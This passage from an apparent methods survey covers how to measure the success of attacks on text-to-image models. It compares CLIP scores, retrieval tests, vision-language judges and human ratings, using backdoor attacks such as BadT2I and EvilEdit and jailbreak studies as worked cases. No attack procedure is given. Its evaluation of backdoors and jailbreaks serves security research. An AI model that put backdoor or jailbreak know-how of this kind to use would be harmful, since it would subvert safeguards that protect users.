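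These factors affect comparisons between papers. Images from unaltered prompts had an average CLIP score of 0.277 in the study by Zhuang, Zhang and Liu, 0.288 in *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection*, and 0.303 here. An attack that scored 0.285 would be above the first average and below the other two. Readers can interpret a CLIP score only if the paper gives the CLIP version, the scale, the exact target text, and the scores of images from a plain request and of unrelated images.

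### The gap between images and texts

Two images of different things often have a higher CLIP similarity than an image and its correct caption, because CLIP places images in one region of its embedding space and texts in another. Researchers call this separation the modality gap.

An example with three numbers per embedding shows the effect. The first two represent the content, and the third is 0.6 for every image and −0.6 for every text.

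| Item | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Picture of a dog | (0.8, 0, 0.6) |
| Picture of a cat | (0.4, 0.69, 0.6) |
| The text "a dog" | (0.8, 0, −0.6) |

Each embedding has a length of about 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products. The picture of the dog and the text "a dog" have the same content, but their cosine is only 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. The pictures of the dog and the cat score higher, at 0.32 + 0.36 = 0.68, because the third number adds 0.36 to every comparison between two images and subtracts 0.36 from every comparison between an image and a text.

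A threshold that works for image similarity therefore does not work for the CLIP score, and vice versa. The gap matters less when comparing several texts with the same image. In the example, it lowers every text's score by the same amount, so the best text still ranks first. The real gap is not perfectly constant, but it is one reason to trust rankings and differences more than raw values.

Because CLIP's training rewards only correct rankings, nothing in it forces the gap to close. *Linear Alignment of Vision-language Models for Image Captioning* (2023) tries to reduce the gap afterwards. It learns a matrix $W$ from captioned images and applies it to the image embedding before taking the cosine:

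$$s_W(x,t) = \max\big\{\cos\big(W E_{\text{img}}(x),\,E_{\text{txt}}(t)\big),\,0\big\}$$

The evaluator then has one more choice to report, because the score depends on the data used to learn $W$.

### Weak sensitivity to word order and relations

CLIP scores are often poor at distinguishing descriptions that use the same words for different scenes, such as "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog." Hua and colleagues cite an explanation from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who argued in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words* (2022) that CLIP-style training does little to reward learning how words combine.

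The training task rarely requires the model to use word order, because the captions that compete with the right one in a batch mostly concern other subjects. If the image shows a dog chasing a cat and the other captions mention buses, pizzas and mountains, the words "dog" and "cat" are enough to identify the right caption. Word order would matter only if the batch also contained "a cat chasing a dog", which rarely happens by chance.

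*Grad-ECLIP* (2025) found a related pattern in short phrases combining a word that fits the image, such as "horse", with one that doesn't. The wrong word alone usually scored lower than "horse", but the combined phrase scored about as high as "horse" alone. The researchers infer that CLIP matches the phrase word by word. This is a serious problem when an attack is meant to turn a red car blue, because a picture of a red car may score almost as well with "a blue car" as with "a car".

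Distinctive words can outweigh obvious mistakes in CLIPScore. *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (2024) examined captions with an inserted error and found that captions scored high when a specific term such as "zebra" or "superman" was correct, even if they said "cookie" instead of "child". The researchers picked these examples because CLIPScore and their own measure disagreed most about them, so they show that the error occurs but not how often.

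Evaluators can recover some of the lost detail by scoring parts of the image separately. In *Harnessing the Spatial-Temporal Attention of Diffusion Models for High-Fidelity Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe three ways a generated image can differ from its text. An object can be missing, have the wrong attribute, or be in the wrong place. For the text "a red car is to the left of a black mailbox", they compute one CLIP similarity for the whole image and one for each object's region, using texts such as "a photo of a red car" for the regions. They use the sum to steer generation, but evaluators could use the same calculation to test a finished image. If the car is black and the mailbox is red, the image still contains every object and color in the text, but both regional scores should be lower. The evaluator would also have to check that the car is on the left,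 because a regional score doesn't measure position unless someone fixes the regions in advance.

It is hard to tell how much newer encoders have reduced these faults. Hua and colleagues cite evidence that further training on near-miss captions can help, and some newer models score better on tests made of such captions. But the rule-based programs that write the wrong captions often produce nonsense or bad grammar, so a model can reject "a beach lying on a dog" as an odd sentence without using the image. An evaluator who wants to rely on a new encoder can test it on generated images that people have checked, measuring how often the correct sentence scores higher than a version that has two words swapped but is still fluent.

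### Writing in the image

If the model draws a backpack with the word "cabin" printed on it, the word can raise the image's CLIP score with "a cabin in a forest" although there is no cabin. CLIP's training images include many signs, packages and book covers whose captions repeat the words in the picture, so its image encoder has learned to respond to writing. Image generators sometimes draw words from the prompt as lettering, so this can happen without the attacker intending it.

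*TextAtlas5M* (2025) used a later version of CLIP to score several collections of images containing text. The model was an open ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B, a set of about two billion captioned web images. Pages from scientific papers scored higher than artificial layouts mixing pictures and text, and the paper concludes that the model has some ability to read. The collections differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the writing. Still, it suggests that training on a larger collection of web images doesn't remove the problem. There is little reason to expect it would, since web captions still repeat the words in pictures.

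A cleaner check is to take the attack's own images that contain writing, blank out the letters and recompute the score. If the score drops sharply, the letters produced much of the apparent match.

### Choosing the target text from a list

Retrieval uses the order of the scores and ignores their size. The evaluator puts the target text in a list with other texts, computes the image's CLIP score with each, and counts a match if the target text comes first. The usual summary is R-precision. If $R$ texts in the list are correct for an image, R-precision is the share of correct texts among the $R$ highest-scoring ones. With a single target text, $R$ is 1, and the average over $N$ images is the share for which the target text wins:

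$$\text{R-precision} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,s(x_i,t_i) > s(x_i,t)\ \text{for every other text } t \text{ in the list}\,\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The result is the same on all three scales of the CLIP score, and the gap between images and texts has little effect on it. The baseline is 1%, the success rate of random guessing among 100 texts.

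The difficulty of the test depends on the other texts in the list. Suppose the list contains the target text, "a cabin in a forest", and 99 random captions about pizzas, aeroplanes and tennis. A picture of a backpack in a forest will probably match the target text best, since no other text mentions a forest. The attack has failed, but R-precision counts it as a success. If the evaluator adds the original prompt, "a backpack in a forest", to the list, the picture should match that best instead.

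A good list therefore contains near misses such as "a cabin on a beach" and "people in a forest". Hua and colleagues describe how to produce many of them with GPT-4, which breaks a caption into its objects, attributes and relations, replaces one with a false alternative of the same grammatical type, and writes a new sentence. Human annotators then check and correct the results, which removes many clumsy sentences that a model could reject without the image.

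Including near misses in the list doesn't fix CLIP's insensitivity to word order. If the list contains both "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog", CLIP's choice between them may be close to random. CLIP may also favor the more detailed of two true texts, such as "a wooden cabin beside a lake in a forest" over "a cabin", so the texts should be about equally detailed and only one should be correct. Running the test on images that an unattacked model made from the target text shows how high the rate of correct choices can go. If CLIP picks the right text for only 80% of those images, an attack that reaches 76% is close to the limit.

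In R-precision, a match also counts the same whether it beats the runner-up by 0.001 or by 0.1. Evaluators can report this margin as well to show how secure the matches are.

### Comparing two descriptions

Another approach converts the images to text first. A vision-language model describes the target image and the generated image, and a language model compares the descriptions. If the target is already text, only the generated image needs a description. Comparing text with text avoids the gap between images and texts. A language model can also distinguish "a dog chasing a cat" from "a cat chasing a dog", provided the descriptions specify which animal is chasing the other.

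The clearest published rules come from research on a different kind of attack, which adds faint noise to a photograph so that a vision-language model describes another image, the target. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) and *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) both have the attacked model describe the altered photograph and the target image, and then have a language model rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. In text-to-image attacks, the system under attack is the image generator, so an evaluator would use an independent model to write the descriptions.

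Shahgir, Khan and colleagues ask for one sentence of at most 20 words, so many details are lost before the comparison starts. A description such as "a wooden cabin in a forest" leaves out the number of windows, the position of the door and usually the season.

The instructions for the comparison remove more. Both teams use the same wording, which tells the scorer to give most weight to the main subject and then the general context. It also tells the scorer to ignore phrasing, sentence structure and "minor variations in detail", and to give a high score when one description contains extra information that doesn't contradict the other. The scale has these bands:

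| Score | Meaning in the instructions |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Nearly the same meaning |
| 0.8–0.9 | Same subject, closely related descriptions |
| 0.7–0.8 | Same subject and core meaning, some details differ |
| 0.5–0.7 | Same subject, but a different perspective or missing details |
| 0.3–0.5 | Same general theme, different descriptions |
| 0.0–0.2 | Different subjects or unrelated meanings |

Nie and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as a success, while Shahgir, Khan and colleagues count a score of 0.5 or more. The scoring instructions allow a score of 0.5 both for descriptions with the same subject and for descriptions that share only a theme. If a scorer often gives exactly 0.5, the two rules can produce noticeably different success rates from the same scores.

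These instructions define a match loosely. For the target "a cabin in a forest", a cabin on a beach has the same main subject and would probably pass. A picture with a cabin and a backpack would pass too, because the backpack counts as extra information, so a pass doesn't show that one object replaced the other. If the attacker wants a blue car, the scorer may treat a red one as a variation in detail.

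Nie and colleagues give examples of images that such a rule would accept. In one, the target was a group of sheep in a grassy field and the original photograph showed a motorboat. Many models described sheep looking out of a red truck or trailer. The main subject had changed as intended, but much of the original remained. They therefore advise reading a high score as agreement in meaning, not as proof that two images look the same.

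The descriptions themselves can be wrong. In another example, the models described one altered photograph whose target was a person in bed with cats, and they disagreed about the number of cats. Deliberately altered photographs may cause more disagreement than ordinary generated images. But if the number of cats matters, the evaluator should ask for it explicitly and check whether a second model agrees.

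The choice of scorer affects the results even when the descriptions and instructions stay the same. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues had two language models, Qwen-3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Terra, rate the same 36,000 pairs of descriptions. Their scores correlated at 0.937, but GPT-6.1 Terra's were 0.116 higher on average. The table gives one attack's success rates, averaged over six attacked models. The researchers were testing a component that this attack does not use, and the first two rows differ in whether that component had trained on the image classes.

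| Test images | Success rate, Qwen-3.8-27B | Success rate, GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, classes used in training | 72.6% | 82.4% |
| ImageNet, other classes | 69.5% | 80.2% |
| ObjectNet, a separate collection of photographs | 53.6% | 68.6% |

A high correlation means the two scorers rank the pairs in nearly the same order. Their success rates can still differ, because the scorer that gives higher scores puts many more pairs above the fixed threshold of 0.5. On ObjectNet, the success rates differ by 15 percentage points for the same images and descriptions.

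An evaluator can adapt the method to a stricter target by changing both prompts. If the attack is meant to change a car's colour, the first prompt should ask for the colour, and the second should treat a different colour as a failure. If the target is a specific photograph of a cabin, no wording is likely to be enough, because two different cabins can have the same description.

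## Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language judge receives the generated image and a question about the target, such as whether the car is blue or how many windows the cabin has. A one-sentence description of the image may leave out the detail that decides the match, because the model writing it isn't given the target. The simplest way to use a judge is to ask a single yes-or-no question, and the most detailed is to give it a written marking scheme.

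### One yes-or-no question

Shahgir and colleagues asked their judges two yes-or-no questions about each image, first whether it matched the target sentence as a caption and then whether it matched the original sentence. If the swap is complete, a judge that makes no mistakes answers yes to the first question and no to the second.

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how close the decision was. If a tree half covers the cabin, the judge may assign yes only a slightly higher probability than no, but the evaluator records the same yes as for a cabin in plain view.

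### The probability of "yes"

Before a vision-language model writes a word, it computes a probability for every word it could write next. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, use the probability of "Yes" as the score. For an image $x$ and a text $t$,

$$\text{VQAScore}(x,t) = P(\text{“Yes”} \mid x,\, q(t))$$

where $q(t)$ is the question "Does this figure show '…'? Please answer yes or no." with the text filled in.

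The table applies this to the forest example, using invented probabilities. The last column multiplies the probability of a yes for the cabin by the probability of any other answer for the backpack, which is one way to score a swap.

| Picture | "Yes" for "a cabin in a forest" | "Yes" for "a backpack in a forest" | Swap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cabin in a forest | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| A backpack in a forest | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
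| People in a forest | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| A cabin and a backpack in a forest | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.11 |

Lin, Pathak and colleagues tested VQAScore on Winoground, a set of 400 items that each contain two images and two easily confused captions. The group score is the percentage of items for which a person or measure picks the right caption for both images and the right image for both captions. It is 85.5% for people, 7.8% for the CLIP score and 46.0% for VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5, a model the team trained by joining CLIP's image encoder to a language model.

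When the team used the same judge's written answers instead of its probabilities, the group score fell to 15.3%. Part of this drop comes from the test, which requires a ranking. If the judge gives the right caption a probability of 0.95 and the wrong one 0.90, VQAScore ranks them correctly, but the judge's written answer to both is yes. With written answers, an item counts only if all four are right, which random guessing would achieve about 6% of the time.

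This matters for attacks because a success rate usually depends on a separate decision about each image. Counting every probability above 0.5 as a match is nearly the same as using the written answers, so it loses most of the advantage of using probabilities. Comparing the target sentence with the original one, as in the table, keeps more of that advantage.

### Splitting the description into questions

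A single question about a long description doesn't show which part of the image is wrong. *TIFA* (2023) turns the description into several questions and scores the image by the share that a question-answering model answers correctly. Its benchmark contains about 4,000 descriptions and 25,000 questions, roughly six per description. Software generated the questions, and a question-answering model filtered out bad ones.

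A later method, Davidsonian, uses only yes-or-no questions and skips any that no longer make sense. If the judge finds no cow, for example, the method doesn't ask whether the moon is over the cow.

For "a cabin in a forest", the questions might be whether there is a cabin, whether there is a forest, and whether the cabin is in the forest. The picture with a cabin and a backpack gets full marks, because nothing in the target sentence mentions a backpack. The evaluator has to add a question about the backpack, for which the right answer is no. If a skipped question counts as wrong, the results are:

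| Picture | Cabin? | Forest? | Cabin in the forest? | No backpack? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cabin in a forest | Right | Right | Right | Right | 4/4 |
| A cabin and a backpack in a forest | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | 3/4 |
| People in a forest | Wrong | Right | Skipped | Right | 2/4 |
| A backpack in a forest | Wrong | Right | Skipped | Wrong | 1/4 |

Only the first picture shows a completed swap, but the average score over all four is 0.625. An evaluator who wants a success rate should count an image only if every answer is right, or at least the answers about the cabin and the backpack. Otherwise, when the description is long, an image can score well on the many easy details without showing the target.

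Splitting a description into separate questions also goes wrong when the description depends on who does what. For a sentence about someone talking happily on the phone while another person sits angrily, Lin, Pathak and colleagues found that Davidsonian produced questions such as "Is the someone happy?" and "Is there another person?". The answer to both could be yes for a picture of an angry caller and a happy sitter. On Winoground, with CLIP-FlanT5 as the judge, Davidsonian's questions gave a group score of 28.3% using probabilities and 9.8% using written answers, compared with 46.0% and 15.3% for one question about the whole sentence.

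Winoground's sentences are unusually tricky. Davidsonian's questions for "the moon is over the cow" were sensible, and many attack targets are at least as simple as that sentence. When an attack has only a few targets, the evaluator can also write the questions by hand.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a written marking scheme that defines each score. Lin, Pathak and colleagues gave human raters a five-point scale, from 1 for an image that does not match the description at all to 5 for an exact match. The scores in between depend on the number and seriousness of the discrepancies. A vision-language judge could use the same scale, but in the forest example the evaluator would still have to say whether a leftover backpack counts as a discrepancy.

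*VQ-VA World* (2025), a paper on models that answer questions with images, offers a stricter rubric to follow. Its judge rates training examples from 0 to 2 against a list of checks. An example gets 2 only if it passes every check, 1 if it fails one or leaves any doubt, and 0 if it contradicts the image. The judge must also write a short justification before the score, which makes its mistakes easier to find.

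Adapted to the forest example, a rubric could read:

| Score | Definition | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cabin in a forest, and no backpack | The cabin |
| 1 | A cabin in a forest, but a backpack remains or the judge is unsure | The cabin and the backpack |
| 0 | No cabin | The backpack; the people |

This rubric still doesn't cover a cabin on a beach. Writing a rubric forces the evaluator to decide such cases in advance, and publishing it lets readers see what counted as a match.

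Rubrics are also useful when a hosted model's probabilities aren't available. GPT-4-Vision's weren't when Lin, Pathak and colleagues tested it, so they used two published methods that ask the model to write a score. These methods got group scores of 36.3% and 34.5% on Winoground. VQAScore did worse with two openly available judges, InstructBLIP (28.5%) and LLaVA-1.5 (29.8%), and better with CLIP-FlanT5.

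### GPT-4o's verdicts on backdoor attacks

In the benchmark *BackdoorDM*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues use GPT-4o to produce three scores: the attack success rate, the preservation score described earlier, and what they call accuracy, the share of requested details that appear when the prompt contains no trigger. In the forest example, GPT-4o would look for a cabin to score attack success, a forest to score preservation, and a backpack and a forest in images from the clean prompt to score accuracy.

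GPT-4o writes the questions, answers them and calculates the score in one step. It returns the questions and answers, so a reader can check them. But because it writes new questions each time, it may score two images from the same prompt on different questions. An evaluator can avoid this by writing the questions once per prompt and calculating the score with ordinary code.

For the attacks that replace a dog with a cat, the team also measured success with a Vision Transformer (ViT), an image classifier with a fixed list of classes. They counted an attack as successful if the ViT assigned the image to any of the classes that correspond to cats.

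| Attack | Success by ViT | Success by GPT-4o | ViT's rate divided by GPT-4o's | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | 95.40% | 96.80% | 0.99 | 5.50% |
| PaaS, textual inversion version | 76.30% | 88.70% | 0.86 | 30.34% |
| PaaS, DreamBooth version | 43.30% | 51.30% | 0.84 | 60.22% |
| BadT2I | 24.80% | 40.30% | 0.62 | 82.19% |
| EvilEdit | 37.10% | 61.10% | 0.61 | 85.25% |

GPT-4o gives a higher rate than ViT for every attack, by between 1.4 and 24 percentage points. The choice of judge also changes the ranking. The DreamBooth version of PaaS scores 6.2 points above EvilEdit by ViT's labels, but 9.8 points below it by GPT-4o's answers.

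The ratio between the two rates falls steadily as preservation rises. A likely reason is that ViT assigns only one label per image. EvilEdit's images keep the street, the sofa or the people from the prompt, and ViT may label one of these even when a cat is present, whereas RickRolling's images show little besides the cat. ViT's results on clean prompts support this explanation, since it gave a dog label to only 48.5 to 54.0% of the images that should have shown a dog.

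The same pattern would appear if GPT-4o tended to report cats in crowded scenes that had none. Lin, Zhou and colleagues report no human check of its answers, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gap comes from each judge. People could settle this by labeling a sample of the images on which the two judges disagree.

For attacks that insert a fixed patch, the mean squared error between pixels provides a separate check on GPT-4o's judgments. BadT2I had a success rate of 99.6% as judged by GPT-4o and an error of 0.0087, while BiBadDiff had 34.1% and 0.2353, so BadT2I did better on both measures.

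The score for clean prompts matters most when testing defences, because a low attack success rate doesn't by itself show that a defence works. A defence called T2IShield reduced the attack success rate, as judged by GPT-4o, to zero for all five attacks in the table, but preservation and accuracy on clean prompts also fell to zero. Either the defended model no longer drew anything the prompts asked for, or something went wrong in the evaluation.

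GPT-4o's success rate for the textual inversion version of PaaS fell from 88.7% to 67.7% when Stable Diffusion 2.0 replaced version 1.5. The row for the patch attack has the same 67.7% success rate and the same preservation score, 67.09%, so one of the rows may be a copying error, and this comparison also needs caution.

### What judges can do that classifiers cannot

Lin, Zhou and colleagues favour GPT-4o mainly because it needs no training for a new target. The original BadT2I study trained a separate classifier for each of its three kinds of target. With GPT-4o, the evaluator only has to change the question. The target can also be a patch, a style or a rare object for which a standard classifier has no class.

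Judges also handle relations and combinations better than the CLIP score does, which matters when an attack changes who is chasing whom or turns one dog into three. On the Winoground items about spatial relations, Lin, Pathak and colleagues report a group score of 57.3% for VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 and 8.5% for the CLIP score. On the counting items, the scores are 54.9% and 7.8%.

A judge isn't always the best tool. *Tuning Just Enough* (March 2026) chooses the evaluator according to the target. It uses the fine-tuned classifiers described earlier for objects and styles. For whole scenes and actions, it uses BLIP-VQA, a small question-answering model, because success on those targets depends on open-ended content or on a relation between two things.

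For whole scenes, the paper asks the vision-language model whether the target phrase is present in the image. For actions, it replaces the specific words with general ones and asks, for example, whether "the people" are holding "the animal". This prevents the model from rejecting a correct action because it has mistaken a dog for another species, but it also allows a picture of the wrong animal to pass.

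The target actions were holding, touching and kissing, and they overlap. Someone who holds a dog is also touching it, so an image of someone holding a dog could still count as a success when the target was touching.

The attacks on Stable Diffusion 3 succeeded in 76 to 77% of cases for actions and in about 98 to 100% for the other targets. *Tuning Just Enough* concludes that actions are harder to manipulate. That may be right, but the rate may also be lower because BLIP-VQA misses actions that are in the images. To distinguish these explanations, the evaluator could prompt the unaltered model for the target action, have people pick out the images that show it, and run BLIP-VQA on those. If BLIP-VQA found the action in only 80% of them, a measured success rate of 76% would be close to the maximum.

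### Question wording

Small changes in a question can affect the result, but how much depends on the judge. Lin, Pathak and colleagues compared 16 wordings of the VQAScore question on Winoground:

| Judge | Lowest group score | Highest group score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-FlanT5 | 40.8% | 46.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 25.8% | 30.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18.2% | 35.0% |

LLaVA-1.5 scored almost twice as high with the best wording as with the worst. Replacing "figure" with "image" made little difference, but dropping the request to answer yes or no lowered its score from 29.8% to 25.8%. The choice of allowed answers had a larger effect. CLIP-FlanT5's score fell from 46.0% to 18.0% when the team asked it to answer "correct" or "wrong" and used the probability of "correct".

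The researchers recommend short, clear questions that name the permitted answers. An evaluator should also publish the exact question and try a few paraphrases on the same images. If the success rate changes by ten points between paraphrases, a five-point difference between two attacks is weak evidence that one attack is better. Reporting only the wording that gives the highest success rate would inflate the result.

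### A tendency to say yes

Some judges answer yes too often. Lin, Pathak and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 Davidsonian's questions about Winoground, and it answered yes to 80% of those whose correct answer was no. Both the questions and the model date from 2023, and plain questions about a single object should cause fewer errors.

Let $t$ be the true success rate, $r$ the share of real matches that get a yes, and $f$ the share of failures that get a yes. The measured rate is

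$$m = t\,r + (1-t)\,f$$

If the attack really turns the backpack into a cabin in 30% of images, and the judge has $r$ = 1 and $f$ = 0.8, the measured rate is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.8 = 86%.

Asking about both sentences makes the measured success rate too low instead of too high. A success requires a yes for the cabin and a no for the backpack. When the swap has worked, this judge still wrongly answers yes for the backpack 80% of the time, so only 20% of the real successes count. If every failed image still shows a backpack, none of them passes, and the measured rate is 0.30 × 0.2 = 6%. The same judge and images can therefore give a measured rate of 86% or 6%, depending on the rule.

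Lin, Pathak and colleagues propose using the probability of "yes" instead of the written answer, because it is less biased. The probability helps with ranking images, but a judge biased towards "yes" also gives high probabilities to images that don't match, so the evaluator can't assume 0.5 is the right threshold.

Control images are a more direct remedy. Images that an unattacked model makes from the original prompt give an estimate of $f$, and images it makes from a plain request for the target give an estimate of $r$, provided that people confirm what they show. The evaluator can then solve the formula for the true rate:

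$$t = \frac{m-f}{r-f}$$

In the example, this gives (0.86 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 30%. With such a poor judge, a small change in the measured rate changes the corrected rate a lot. A measured rate of 84% would give 20%.

*Tuning Just Enough* lists a 0% success rate for the unaltered model, including on the targets that BLIP-VQA judged. Taken at face value, this means BLIP-VQA never gave a false yes. But an exact zero is surprising for actions, because a model asked for a boy pointing at a dog will probably sometimes draw him touching it.

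### Refusals

A hosted judge may refuse to assess an image that shows violence or nudity, and the evaluator then has to decide how to count the refusal. Suppose a judge answers yes for 60 images, answers no for 20 and refuses 20. The success rate is 60% if refusals count as failures, 75% if the evaluator leaves them out, and 80% if they count as successes.

Leaving out the images that a vision-language model refuses to judge is safe only if refusals are unrelated to the attack's success. When the target is violent, the model will probably refuse most often on the images that show it clearly, so the remaining images will understate the attack's success rate. Evaluators should report the number of refusals and send the refused images to a model they run themselves or to human raters. If they want to compare attacks rather than measure harm, they can also use harmless targets, which rarely cause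 refusals.

### Cost

The number of questions grows quickly. In their larger experiment, Shahgir and colleagues attacked 1,000 pairs of sentences ten times each and generated five images per attack, for a total of 50,000 images. Two questions per image make 100,000 answers, and six would make 300,000. They kept this practical by using InstructBLIP, which runs on the evaluator's own hardware. The attacks, image generation and automatic evaluation together took about 500 hours on a single graphics card.

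Lin, Zhou and colleagues put all the questions about an image into one request, which saves calls to a hosted model, but the answer to one question may influence the next. VQAScore takes little compute per question, because the evaluator needs only the probability of a known answer and the model doesn't have to write anything. An evaluator can also use a classifier for clear cases and a judge for the rest, as long as they check a sample of the clear cases too.

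### Changes in hosted models

The company that runs a hosted judge can update or withdraw it, and other researchers may then not be able to reproduce a published success rate. Even a small change in the judge's strictness can affect the success rate when many images lie near the threshold. When Shahgir, Khan and colleagues compared descriptions, changing the scorer moved one success rate by 15 percentage points, although an update to a single model may have a smaller effect.

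A judge with published weights avoids the problem, since anyone can run the same version later. An evaluator who needs a hosted model should record its exact version and settings, and keep the images, questions and answers. It also helps to keep a fixed set of images with human labels and have the judge rescore them before each experiment. If the judge's answers have changed, the new success rates aren't comparable with the old ones until the evaluator rescores the old images.

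## Agreement with human judgement

Evaluators check how often a measure is right by comparing its results with human judgements. Fixed-image targets are an exception, because the pixel error already shows how close the copy is. For most other targets, an image matches if a viewer would say it shows the target, so human judgement is the natural reference.

Human labels contain errors too. Suppose three people label every image, each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right about 97% of the time, so even a perfect judge would appear to be wrong on about 3% of the images. In practice, people tend to mislabel the same ambiguous images, such as one of a half-hidden cabin, so a majority vote removes fewer errors than this calculation suggests.

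The question raters are asked also matters. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024) argue that ratings on a scale are subjective and often include opinions about quality and style. A rater may give an ugly picture of a cabin a low score even though it clearly shows a cabin. Asking whether a sentence describes the picture makes such opinions less likely to affect the answer.

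People also agree more on some subjects than on others. *CulturalFrames* (2025) collected ratings of images made from prompts about different cultures and compared them with six automatic measures. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the images identically and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The correlation between people was only 0.38, and all six measures agreed with people less than that. A measure that reached 0.35 there would be nearly as consistent with people as they are with each other, but 0.35 would be poor on a task where people reach 0.7.

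### Accuracy, F1 and Cohen's kappa

Suppose people and a judge label the same 100 images:

| | People: match | People: no match |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: match | 14 | 6 |
| Judge: no match | 6 | 74 |

Accuracy is the share of images on which the judge and people agree, which here is (14 + 74) / 100 = 0.88. A judge that always answered "no match" would already reach 0.80, because people found a match in only 20 of the 100 images.

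F1 ignores the images that both sides reject. With $TP$ for the matches that the judge finds, $FP$ for its false matches and $FN$ for the matches it misses,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

In the example, F1 is 28 / (28 + 6 + 6) = 0.70. The judge that always outputs "no" has an F1 of 0.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected from two raters who give each answer as often as these two do, but at random, then

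$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Both sides label 20% of the images a "match", so $p_e$ = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 and kappa is (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.63. The judge that always answers "no" gets a kappa of 0. Kappa can also measure agreement between two people, and it works with more than two possible answers.

### Four automatic judges on 200 attack images

Shahgir and colleagues made the most direct comparison on attack images because they needed a judge for their object-swapping attack. Three unpaid volunteers, all native English speakers and none of them an author, labelled 200 randomly chosen images. The researchers treated the majority vote as the ground truth.

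The three pairs of volunteers had kappas of 0.659, 0.736 and 0.779. For all three together, Gwet's AC1 was 0.765. AC1 is similar to kappa, but its estimate of chance agreement distorts the result less when one answer is very common. The volunteers agreed well but not perfectly, even though they only had to choose which of two short sentences fitted the picture.

The researchers then compared two vision-language judges and two versions of CLIP with the majority vote. CLIP-336 takes larger images. The three-outcome columns separate images that still match the original sentence from images that match both sentences or neither. The other columns group all of these as failures.

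| Judge | Accuracy, success or failure | F1 | Accuracy, three outcomes | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| CLIP | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| CLIP-336 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

When classifying attacks as successes or failures, InstructBLIP got 28 of the 200 images wrong, LLaVA-1.5 got 34 and CLIP got 60. The difference between InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 could easily be chance, since an accuracy of 0.86 on 200 images has a 95% margin of error of about five percentage points. The gap to CLIP is much too large to be chance. When classifying the images into three outcomes instead of two, InstructBLIP made 42 errors. The additional 14 confused one kind of failure with another, so they don't affect the success rate.

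CLIP's figures depend on a threshold, $\gamma$. An image counted as a success if its score for the target sentence was above $1-\gamma$ and its score for the original sentence was below $\gamma$, with $\gamma$ = 0.0034 for the first version of CLIP. Raw CLIP similarities never come near 0.9966, so these scores are presumably probabilities computed from the two similarities. At a temperature of 0.01, the image's similarity to the target sentence would then have to exceed its similarity to the original by about 0.057.

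Shahgir and colleagues chose the value of $\gamma$ that gave the highest F1, and they mention no separate set of images for choosing it. If they used the 200 test images, CLIP's F1 is the highest that any threshold could give on those images, and it would probably be a little lower on new ones. The two vision-language judges had no threshold to tune, so the comparison favours CLIP, but CLIP still performed worse. However, a threshold chosen for accuracy instead of F1 might have raised CLIP's accuracy somewhat.

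An accuracy of 0.70 may be worth very little. If the 200 images had succeeded at the attack's overall rate of 26.4%, a judge that always said no would have scored 0.74. The F1 values suggest that successes were more common in the sample. If 0.84 is InstructBLIP's F1 for successes, its 14% of errors imply that it correctly found successes in about 37% of the images:

$$\frac{2 \times 0.37}{2 \times 0.37 + 0.14} \approx 0.84$$

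People must then have counted at least 37% as successes, so labelling everything a failure would have scored at most 0.63. CLIP would have scored at least 0.07 higher.

InstructBLIP was probably somewhat less reliable than a volunteer, though the comparison is rough. If chance agreement among the volunteers was between 0.33 and 0.5, their kappas imply that two of them chose the same one of the three outcomes for 77 to 89% of the images. InstructBLIP agreed with the majority on 79%, near the bottom of that range, even though a majority vote is usually easier to agree with than one person's answer.

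All four models date from 2023 or earlier. Judges probably still rank above CLIP for this kind of target, but the accuracies are weak evidence of how accurate newer judges are.

### A study in which CLIP agreed well

CLIP agreed much better with human judgement in *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models*. Four annotators rated how well 200 generated images matched the target text, and the researchers sorted the images into three bins by CLIP score.

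| Human rating | CLIP score below 0.23 | 0.23 to 0.26 | Above 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not aligned | 39 | 7 | 3 |
| Partially aligned | 5 | 47 | 8 |
| Fully aligned | 4 | 9 | 78 |

In the top bin, 88% of images were rated fully aligned, compared with 14% in the middle bin and 8% in the lowest. The bins agreed with the human ratings for 164 images (82%), giving a kappa of about 0.72. CLIP's accuracy is 0.88 if a score above 0.26 counts as a match and only "fully aligned" counts as correct.

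These figures may be somewhat optimistic. If the researchers set the bin edges after seeing the ratings, they tuned CLIP to the test images. The threshold in the earlier comparison may have been tuned the same way. The table also has only one rating per image, so it doesn't show how often the four annotators disagreed.

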